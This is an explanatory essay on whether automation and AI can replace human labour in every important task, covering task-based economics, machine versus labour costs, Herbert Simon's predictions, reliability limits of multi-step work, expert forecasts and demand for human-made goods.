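# Can automation replace human labour in every important task, and when do people stay cheaper than machines?

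## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Automation is the use of machines or programs to do work that people did before. Examples include power looms, dishwashers and cash machines. Economists have argued for two centuries about what becomes of the people whose work machines take over. Part of the argument is about whether machines can do all the work that matters, and the rest is about money. A firm has to recover a machine's purchase price and running costs, so it may keep hiring people for work that a machine could do. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made both disputes more pressing, because software now does a good deal of office work that earlier machines could not do.

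### Jobs and tasks

Economists who study automation mostly count tasks first and jobs second. A task is a unit of work that yields a definable result, such as a typed letter or a clean floor. A job is a bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a family of jobs with differing mixes of tasks (*The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, 2026). Adam Smith's eighteenth-century account of the workshop, as retold in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002), already treats production as a series of separate steps, each with its own tools. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database now catalogues work by task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation.

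A pharmacy technician, for example, works under a pharmacist's supervision and might spend most of the day on six tasks: typing prescriptions into the computer, settling with the insurer what the patient owes, counting tablets into bottles, labelling the bottles, unpacking deliveries onto the shelves, and handing medicines over at the counter, where some customers are confused or in pain.

A machine that counts tablets automates one of the technician's six tasks. The job remains, with the small new task of refilling the machine. Suppose counting took a fifth of the working day. A village pharmacy with one technician saves an hour and a half a day but still needs a person at the counter. A mail-order pharmacy with fifty technicians could fill the same number of bottles with about forty. The same machine doing the same task therefore affects jobs differently in the two pharmacies.

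Estimates of automation risk change a great deal when researchers assess tasks instead of whole jobs. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn allowed for the variety of tasks inside occupations that looked automatable, the share of jobs at high risk fell to between 9 and 14 per cent across the rich countries of the OECD. Their work dates from 2016, well before today's AI, so the drop is more instructive than the level. The same review reports that 80 per cent of American workers held jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed to language models such as GPT-4, released in 2023. Exposed means roughly that a model could do the task or speed it up a good deal. This is not a forecast that 80 per cent of jobs will go, since a tenth of the tasks can be a small part of a job. For the technician, it is less than one task out of six.

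Adding up tasks one at a time can mislead, because the order of the tasks and the kind of task automated also matter. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes research by Demirer and colleagues in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps and firms then regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. In the pharmacy, typing in the prescription, dealing with the insurer and printing the label follow one another on the same computer, so a single program could do all three without handing anything back to a person. Counting tablets and serving customers are not part of such a run. The same survey covers a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, which separates automation that raises the expertise a job demands from automation that lowers it. Only the kind that lowers it predicted stagnant wages and lost jobs.

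Augmentation means that a tool makes someone more productive at a task the person still does. In Langlois's example, a carpenter with power tools still assembles the house, whereas a machine makes the plywood and people tend the machine. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates tasks country by country, similarly labels a task "augmentation-only" when technology mainly raises the worker's output and people stay central to the work. Whether a tool counts as automation or augmentation can depend on whether one looks at a single task or the whole job. The tablet counter automates a task, but at the level of the job it helps the technician get through more prescriptions. Quite a few disputes over whether AI replaces people or assists them arise because one side looks at the task and the other at the job.

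### Three questions that people run together

Three questions need separate answers. Can a machine do the task? Is it cheaper than a person? If it is, does the total amount of human work fall? A machine that can do a task may cost more than a person, and using a cheaper machine may not reduce the total amount of human work. In public discussion, people often skip these steps and conclude that human work will fall because a machine can do the task.

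A task is technically feasible for a machine if the machine can do it to the required standard. If a pharmacy needs near-perfect counts, a machine that fills bottles with tablets but gets the number wrong in one bottle in fifty has not done the technician's task, however fast it runs.

A task is worth automating if a machine can do it at a lower full cost than a person. A pill counter works equally well in a village pharmacy and a mail-order pharmacy, but only the mail-order pharmacy may fill enough bottles to justify the price. Li and colleagues estimated how often automation would be worth the cost for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations where it could be used, surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate the work has to be, and estimated the cost of training a system to that accuracy. For firms acting on their own,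 automation would pay for itself on only about 11 per cent of the wages paid for those tasks.

Most of that saving came from partial automation, where software does part of a task and a person does the rest. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but getting from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much, so a firm stops when further accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves. The 11 per cent figure may not apply more widely, because it comes from a model of one kind of AI and assumes that each firm pays for its own system. When the researchers let all firms with the same task share one system, the share worth automating rose sharply.

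Even if machines could do every task, some tasks might not be worth automating. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing capacity into any kind of useful work. Computing capacity, or compute, is finite at any moment and has a price. Some tasks could use so much compute that the economy does better to leave them to people and use the compute elsewhere.

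Even when a machine can do a task more cheaply than a person, total human work may rise or fall. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) summarises the standard framework, which has three forces. Displacement takes tasks away from workers. Productivity makes output cheaper, which can raise demand for the tasks people still do. Reinstatement adds new tasks for people. In the pharmacy, the counter displaces some of the technician's hours, cheaper dispensing may bring in more prescriptions, and the time saved may go into a new vaccination service. Whether the pharmacy ends up with more technicians depends on the sizes of these effects, and the result for one shop may not hold for the occupation or the country.

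### What a worker costs and what a robot costs

Comparing the cost of a person with that of a machine requires three terms. Capital cost, or capex, is the money a firm spends up front on a machine and its installation. Operating cost, or opex, is recurring spending on wages, energy, software, maintenance and supervision. Fully loaded labour cost is what an employer pays for an hour of someone's work, including the wage, benefits, payroll taxes and other expenses of employing them.

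A popular argument holds that human workers will stay cheaper than robots because a worker is only an operating cost, while a robot is a capital cost plus an operating cost. This is partly true. A firm can usually cut a worker's hours from one month to the next, but once it buys a robot, it has spent the money whether or not the robot has anything to do.

Whether a machine is cheaper than a person depends on how large its costs are once the firm spreads the purchase price over all the hours the machine works in its lifetime, and on how much it gets done in each hour. The number of cost items on each side doesn't settle the question. A washing machine has both a capital cost and an operating cost, yet few households that own one go back to paying somebody to scrub their sheets. The popular claim may be true of a robot that works two hours a day in a low-wage country and false of the same robot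 working three shifts in a high-wage one, so the costs have to be calculated for each task.

Both people and machines can involve upfront and ongoing costs. Employers spend money upfront to recruit and train people. A firm can rent a robot or pay for AI software by use, so that its own books show only an operating cost. The supplier then bears the capital cost, recovers it through the fee, and can spread it over many customers.

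### What makes a task important

Whether machines can replace people in every important task depends on what "important" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

People sometimes call a task important because it employs many workers, as driving, cleaning and serving customers do. We can measure this kind of importance by the number of workers or the hours they work. Anyone worried about unemployment has this meaning in mind.

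A task may also be important because it produces a lot of value, measured in money. The few hundred engineers who design a best-selling chip make up a tiny share of employment, but their work is worth a great deal of money. If machines took over such tasks but not the common, poorly paid ones, most people would keep their jobs, but the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, could fall sharply.

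A task may be important because the rest of the economy depends on it. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if, roughly, the economy cannot keep growing without getting more and more of it or paying an ever higher price for it. His candidates include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if its quantity can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples are hospitality, design, customer support, arts and crafts, and possibly the work of academic economists. He offers these lists only as illustrations, because the boundary will shift with what people want in the future.

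The three meanings pick out different tasks. Customer support employs many people, and it is on Restrepo's supplementary list. The crews who keep a power grid running are few and earn a small share of national income, yet very little else works without them. Pay is a poor guide to how much depends on a job because a wage reflects what one more worker would add. When there are already enough grid engineers, one more adds little, so their pay doesn't reflect how much would be lost if there were none. Machines could therefore take over nearly all of today's working hours while people still did a task on which everything else depends. Machines could also do all the work that growth requires while millions of people go on cooking, teaching music and answering complaints.

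### Herbert Simon's prediction

In the first years of business computing, people already distinguished between what a machine could do and what was economically worth having it do. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on whether the computer could do the work and more on economic and other consequences.

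Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped found the field of AI, gave the idea its best-known form when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers usually date the sentence to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but it comes from a 1960 essay. It has become a stock example of early overconfidence about AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that people often quote it without its context. In the essay, Simon began the sentence with "Technologically". He began the next with "Economically", and in it he expected people to keep their "greatest comparative advantage" in certain kinds of job.

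Comparative advantage in a task belongs to whoever gives up the least other output to do it, even if someone else does it better. Simon thought people would have a comparative advantage in manual work on rough and irregular ground, in some problem-solving that follows no set procedure, and in services that require meeting face to face. He also expected people to do less of an organisation's daily work and more of the upkeep of the system that does it.

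Simon was wrong about the date, since after twenty years machines still could not do every kind of work a person can do. His prediction of how people and machines would divide work fared better, and in 2002 Langlois judged that it had held up remarkably well. Langlois added the reason that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that excel at one narrow task. The AI models of 2026 weaken that argument, since a single model can now write software, draft letters and prove theorems.

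Simon was just as firm that people would still have jobs. In a letter published in The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he replied to the economist Robert Heilbroner, who had criticised the book for playing down long-run unemployment. Simon agreed that machines had pushed workers out of farming and manufacturing, but said they had not pushed them out of the labour market. After half a century of rapid technical change, American unemployment was below 4 per cent, which he took as evidence that "economic institutions, not technology" set the level of employment.

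Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) reconstructs Simon's theoretical case from the book's opening chapter. The case begins with horses, which breeders soon raised in smaller numbers when engines took over their work and demand fell. The number of people does not follow demand in this way. In Simon's simple model, labour is the only input in fixed supply, and savers provide as much capital as firms want at a steady interest rate. The owners of capital then cannot keep the gains from better technology, so wages rise. Simon allowed an exception for a technology that needed so much capital that it drove interest rates sharply upward. The result depends heavily on the steady interest rate. The economist Ben Moll commented on the article that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo had a model in which the result breaks down because capital does not flow in so freely.

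Simon expected machines to learn any task and people to keep working anyway. At the end of 2026, AI agents, which are programs that do many-step work on a computer with little supervision, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week on American city streets, according to Fortune ("Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...", November 2026). Many other robots weld, lift and sort in factories and warehouses that people have arranged to suit them.

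## What machines still cannot do reliably, and whether any task is out of reach for good

Simon got the date wrong, but his claim that machines could eventually do any work a person can do rests on a short argument about what people are, not on the date.

### The argument that no task is beyond a machine

The argument that no task is permanently out of reach for machines starts from the premise that people are physical systems. When a nurse finds a vein or a lawyer drafts a lease, a brain and a body do the work, and they obey the same physical laws as everything else. People who believe in an immaterial soul will disagree, but a soul would defeat the argument only if it changed what the nurse's hands do in a way no physical process could match. Whether a machine would experience anything is a separate question, since it could find the vein without feeling anything.

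The argument's second premise is that for any task a person does, somebody could in principle build a machine that gets the same result. This is narrower than the claim that any physical system can do what another does, which is false because a stone cannot tell the time. The machine might closely copy how a person works, or it might get the result by other means, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Either is enough, because the result defines the task. If both premises hold, no task is beyond machines in principle.

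The second premise is more contentious if the machine has to be a digital computer, because the computer must then be able to calculate whatever matters in how a brain works. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denied this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Penrose held that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that those statements are true. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and often they don't. Even if Penrose were right, his argument would rule out only digital computers, and an engineer could still build a machine that used whatever physics the brain uses.

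The argument seems sound, except for work such as jury service, where the point is that a person does it. But it doesn't establish when machines will be able to do a task, what they will cost or how reliable they will be. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but we can't tell from it when a fusion power station will open or what its electricity will cost. Human workers similarly show only that their tasks are physically possible. The argument would still be correct if the first machine able to dress a struggling toddler arrived in 2300 and cost billions of dollars. A machine that succeeded only one time in three would also satisfy the argument, though no nursery would use it.

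### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Economists have mostly asked why computers took over some tasks quickly but not others. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, but almost none can state the rules they follow. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had changed. In traditional programming, a programmer has to spell out every step, so computers took over tasks such as bookkeeping and typing, whose steps can be spelled out. Nobody can do the same for managing a team or cleaning a hotel room, so people still do both, although managers are at the top of the pay scale and cleaners are near the bottom.

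Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine needs no judgement, as a car factory does when it bolts a robot to the floor and delivers every part to it in the same position. They can also use machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

Machine learning has largely overcome the paradox for work done in text. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 judgements of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the O\*NET database, made by workers experienced in those tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will do most text-based tasks to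 a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Success rates also rose gradually across many kinds of task at once, so no group of text tasks is obviously protected by its reliance on tacit knowledge.

Polanyi's paradox persists partly because experts apply standards they haven't written down. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program may reject a change that works because it doesn't fit how the project does things. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests whether AI agents can meet such standards. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers helped build the first version, in June 2026, and each task took 40 hours of effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an agent gets a real issue from a real project, and its fix is graded with hidden tests and a maintainer's checklist on correctness,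 side effects, style and the project's conventions.

Cognition released version 2.0 of its benchmark in October 2026. The best score that Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 49.1 per cent, for its own Claude Fable 5.2. In the first version, at least, Cognition counts the share of acceptable fixes separately from the score, so this result doesn't mean that maintainers would accept half of the model's work. The issues are deliberately hard, but models that finish a day's programming unaided still fall well short of what a careful maintainer wants on such problems.

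### Seeing and moving

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people still find it difficult, while seeing feels easy because they don't notice the hard part.

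*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly measuring what machines still cannot do reliably. It has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants, and at least one model got each question wrong while the researchers were writing it. Eighteen models then answered every question six times without search or other tools.

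On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent of all the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Models often miscounted objects by one or lost track of something partly hidden. Four people also tried each original question. Over the full pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76 per cent) and best on vision (84 per cent), whereas models scored 98 per cent on mathematics and rule-following and 83 per cent on vision. The scores of people and models can't be compared directly, because they come from different sets of questions and the researchers picked the questions to make models fail, but the order of the categories can be. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

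More reasoning helped little with images. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, from low to high increased its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematics but only 3 on vision. Better models did help, with the share of vision families answered fully consistently rising from 31 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2. So Moravec's paradox still describes which tasks are harder, but the gap in perception is closing quickly.

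Machines are further behind in movement. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure reported on humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human shape) that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour managed 9 per cent. Learning from examples therefore works for both writing and physical tasks, but examples of physical tasks are much scarcer. People wrote billions of documents for their own purposes long before anyone trained a model on them, but they did not record how hard their fingertips pressed when they made a bed.

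Factories are in some ways easier for robots than homes, because engineers have already removed most of the surprises. Robots have welded car bodies under those conditions for decades. Humanoids are meant for the remaining work, where parts lie loose in bins and people deal with whatever goes wrong. In October 2026 Audi was testing humanoids at its Production Lab in Ingolstadt, Germany, on one such job, picking components from bins and putting them in the order the assembly stations need. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept. A forecaster quoted on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page calls humanoids experimental and lists cost, speed, and immature perception and dexterity among the reasons.

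Sequencing parts is a revealing test because the picking is repetitive and the skill lies in handling exceptions, such as a bin with the wrong label, a part snagged on its neighbour, or a bracket with a bent corner that a worker would set aside without thinking. A robot that handles the ordinary case but stops at every exception still needs a person nearby, so it automates only part of the task.

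### Why small error rates matter

Exceptions matter because most useful work has many steps, and each step can fail. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. Ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time will all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
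|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

To complete a hundred-step job 99 times out of 100, a machine can fail at no more than about one step in ten thousand. Raising its success rate on each step from 95 to 99 per cent cuts the errors to a fifth, and the machine then finishes the job about one time in three instead of almost never.

Checks and retries can make a task with many steps more reliable. Suppose a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a check catches every failure, and the machine then tries once more with the same odds. Both tries fail only once in 400 times, so ten steps succeed together 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the check and retry. If the check catches only half of the failures, the figure drops to 77 per cent. Retries therefore depend on a good check, the ability to undo the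 failed step, and a real chance that the second try will go differently from the first.

Software meets the first two conditions better than most work does, because programmers can run tests and restore the earlier version. That is one reason AI agents have advanced further in software than in any other field. Even so, firms have been slow to stop supervising them. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and people were still closely involved in the rest.

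The third condition often fails. Kelly and colleagues scored models on the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would manage this about 61 per cent of the time. The top five models did better, averaging 86 per cent, because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. This clustering helps in a long chain of ordinary steps, most of which contain no trap, but it makes retries less useful. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, where another try would not have helped.

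Having a different company's model check the answer does not always help either, because both models may fail on the same problem. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

People make mistakes as well. On the final test, a single person was right 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had already removed the questions that people found hardest. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human equivalent of the models' 86 per cent consistency figure. But different people tend to make different mistakes, and offices have long relied on this when they require a second signature on a cheque or have a colleague read a contract. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

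Driving sometimes fails all three conditions, as Waymo's problems in November 2026 show. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the company's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another was involved in an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A car cannot undo its entry into a work zone, and three cars running the same software made the same mistake in the same place.

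California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after a series of incidents, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, but Waymo's corrective steps did not stop the problem. After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

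Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported the same month, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. A low average crash rate can coexist with problems in work zones, because nearly all miles are ordinary and work zones have more of the rare and strange cases. Whether freeway driving counts as technically feasible for a machine therefore depends on who sets the standard. Waymo's cars drive better than people as measured by average injuries, but in November 2026 they did not yet meet the regulator's standard for freeways, which gives special weight to recurring hazards.

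### When researchers expect machines to do everything

The most recent large survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treated it as the latest early this year. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years later.

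The gap of two generations is odd because an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2026 review attributes the later date to the fact that full automation of labour also requires businesses to deploy the machines. The survey's wording rules that out, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, which Grace and colleagues list as a possible cause of the gap.

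The paper also suggests other reasons why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. People may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks.

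The survey contains good evidence that wording alone can move such dates a long way. Half of the people were given three probabilities and supplied the years, and the other half were given three years and supplied the probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. If such a small change can double the forecast, a warm-up exercise about specific jobs could plausibly account for a good part of the 69-year gap. Someone who imagines "every task" may think of a list of skills, while someone who imagines a truck driver's whole week will probably think of exceptions such as a broken tail-lift or an absent customer, which may explain much of the later date. This is a guess, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason.

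Both questions also cover price as well as capability, because they require machines to be better *and* cheaper. A machine that could do every task, but cost more than human wages in some of them, would not meet either definition. In Restrepo's model, people could stay cheaper in some tasks permanently, because scarce compute may be better used elsewhere.

A smaller, newer survey accounts for price differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers a panel gave in April and May 2026. The panel was asked when a commercial system would beat a top-tenth professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before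 2100 and, if so, put the midpoint at 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047. These dates are close to the older survey's 2047, even though the target is easier because it leaves out physical work and a tenth of the rest.

Forecasts like these have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected less progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI would probably outperform the best human teams at AI research at some point in 2027. AI research is only one occupation, and not a physical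 one, but several of the 2023 respondents had picked jobs of this kind as the last to be automated. When Grace and colleagues sorted the answers, "computer and mathematical" work came first with 91 nominations, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts.

The 2023 respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. At that time, humanoid robots were still failing in nearly half of Figure's trials with beds, towels and living rooms.

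## Tasks for which people want, or the law requires, a human

Some work could stay with people even if a machine copied it perfectly, because the buyer is partly paying for the person. Someone who buys a ticket to a piano recital wants to watch a pianist play, and a loudspeaker producing exactly the same sound would be a different, cheaper product. The same goes for most sport, for weddings and funerals, and for some care and hospitality work. By contrast, people still make hotel beds because machines do it badly, and that reason will disappear if the machines improve. Few guests would object to a robot that made their bed as well as a person does.

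Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, calls these products human-intrinsic goods. A product qualifies if buyers would pay less for an identical result on learning that it came from a machine. This test works better on tasks than on jobs, because one job can include both kinds of task. A hotel guest doesn't care whether a person or a machine programmed the key card, but may care whether a person was at the desk at midnight after a cancelled flight.

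A preference for human work protects that work only where buyers can find out whether a person did it. If a shop can pass off machine-made pottery as handmade, the potter loses the sale even though the customer wanted handmade work. People are also poor judges of their own preferences, so it helps to look at what they buy.

### What people do when they know a machine did the work

For *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the same short story in December 2024, which the AI model GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of the readers that AI had written it and let the rest believe that Brown had. They stopped the readers midway and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to read the ending.

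Readers who knew about the AI thought the story less authentic and less worthy of publication, but the two groups' average bids for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents. More than a third of all readers said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no clear difference to their bids either. The stakes were tiny, and people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, so buyers choosing a novel in a bookshop may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to give less weight to studies that only ask for opinions, such as *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), in which people judged art described as human-made more valuable than art described as AI-made.

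*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose between a sympathetic reply from a person and one from ChatGPT, with the source of each correctly labelled. Across the studies, participants chose the person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and said that these made them feel more heard. The pattern was the same in the last study, in which participants wrote about events in their own lives and received replies written for them.

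The people writing the replies were strangers, so the studies are weak evidence of how a machine compares with a friend or a therapist someone has seen for ten years. But the preference for a person was modest. Participants chose the machine about four times in ten when both replies were free, and outside the studies a machine would usually be much cheaper than a person.

### Imas's argument that spending will move toward people

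A modest preference for human work today could matter more as people get richer. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that AI will push spending toward what he calls the relational sector, work that people value partly because a human does it. He includes craft, performance, teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality.

Imas's argument starts from farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Americans did not eat less, but food became cheap, and because people can only eat so much, they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Economists call a good income-elastic if spending on it rises faster than income. Imas cites estimates by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that the effect of rising income on what people want accounts for over three quarters of such shifts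 between sectors, and that changes in relative prices account for the rest.

Imas then has to show that human-made goods are the income-elastic ones. He argues that people want some things partly because others can't have them, and that this desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarász, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be excluded from it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid 44 per cent more for a human-made art print if it was the only copy than if there were many, but only 21 per cent more if AI had made the print. The bidders seem to have assumed that anything an AI makes can be made again.

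He also compares spending by rich and poor households. In 2022 the top fifth of American households by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. The relational categories together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But that number doesn't separate the two reasons for hiring a person. A parent who pays for a human tutor in 2026 may want a human, or may not know of a machine that teaches as well. Patients who want a nurse beside them when they get bad news may be happy for software to update their charts.

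Imas's best-known example is Starbucks, which sells a product that machines can easily make. The company automated more of its coffee-making and ran its cafés with fewer workers, then decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited "handwritten notes on cups", ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. The case shows that automation can hurt a firm even when it is technically feasible. But customers may have stayed for the ceramic cups and seats rather than the baristas, and they may also have wanted shorter queues. The example would be stronger if Starbucks had changed only the number of baristas and published the sales.

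Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and claims only that people will still do a substantial part of the economy's work. He expects this mainly in rich countries, and worries about poorer ones that depend on making commodities for export. His argument also requires the gains from AI to reach many people, because a small class of very rich owners could not use enough human services to employ everyone else.

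### What would have to be true for the labour share to hold up

Suppose machines do all other work, so that wages come only from goods that people want humans to provide. If national income is 100 and people spend 40 on such goods, the labour share is at most 40 per cent, and somewhat less because part of that spending pays for things like concert halls and lighting. If income then grows to 1,000, the labour share stays the same only if people still spend 40 per cent of their income on these goods and workers still receive the same share of that spending.

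For labour's share of income to hold steady, spending on human-made goods must grow at least in proportion to income, so it has to reach 400. Because the number of workers has barely changed, buyers must be willing to pay about ten times as much for an hour of a singer's or a nurse's time. If they will pay only five times as much, singers and nurses are still far better off than before, but labour's share of income halves.

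Workers keep their share of income only if people also continue to produce the goods and services. If people go on spending 40 per cent of their income on nursing, but half of that spending shifts to nursing done by robots, the owners of the robots receive that half.

Trammell shows that even a weak taste for human work could meet the first condition. In his example a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods no more than 1, so nobody in this world is especially keen on human work. Keep *L* fixed at 1, since the number of people is limited, and let *K* grow. The price of each good follows the satisfaction from one more unit of it, which gives these results:

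| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, one more is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend their money on human-made goods, which are still scarce.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall toward zero in the long run. His main reason is that the example assumes a fixed list of machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day spend nearly everything on songs, since nobody needs endless horses, cheese and yurts. Instead people invented cars and smartphones, which no quantity of horses could replace. In the formula, inventions raise the ceiling of 10. Trammell also gives another version of the formula. If the ceiling rises in step with the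 quantity of machine-made goods in that version, human-made goods take 9 per cent of spending when both are 10 and 1 per cent when both are 100.

Recent American history fits this better than it fits the table. Trammell cites work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods. But as the country grew richer, labour's share of income fell, because firms kept finding new uses for machines.

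Time also limits demand for human work, because watching a play or talking to a guide takes hours that people could spend on something else, and machine-made alternatives keep getting better. Trammell thinks that riders who prefer a driverless Waymo would not take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free. Human work also competes for spending with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, and with contests such as lawsuits and wars, in which each side spends more because the other does. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6 per cent of GDP, about half of what mining contributes.

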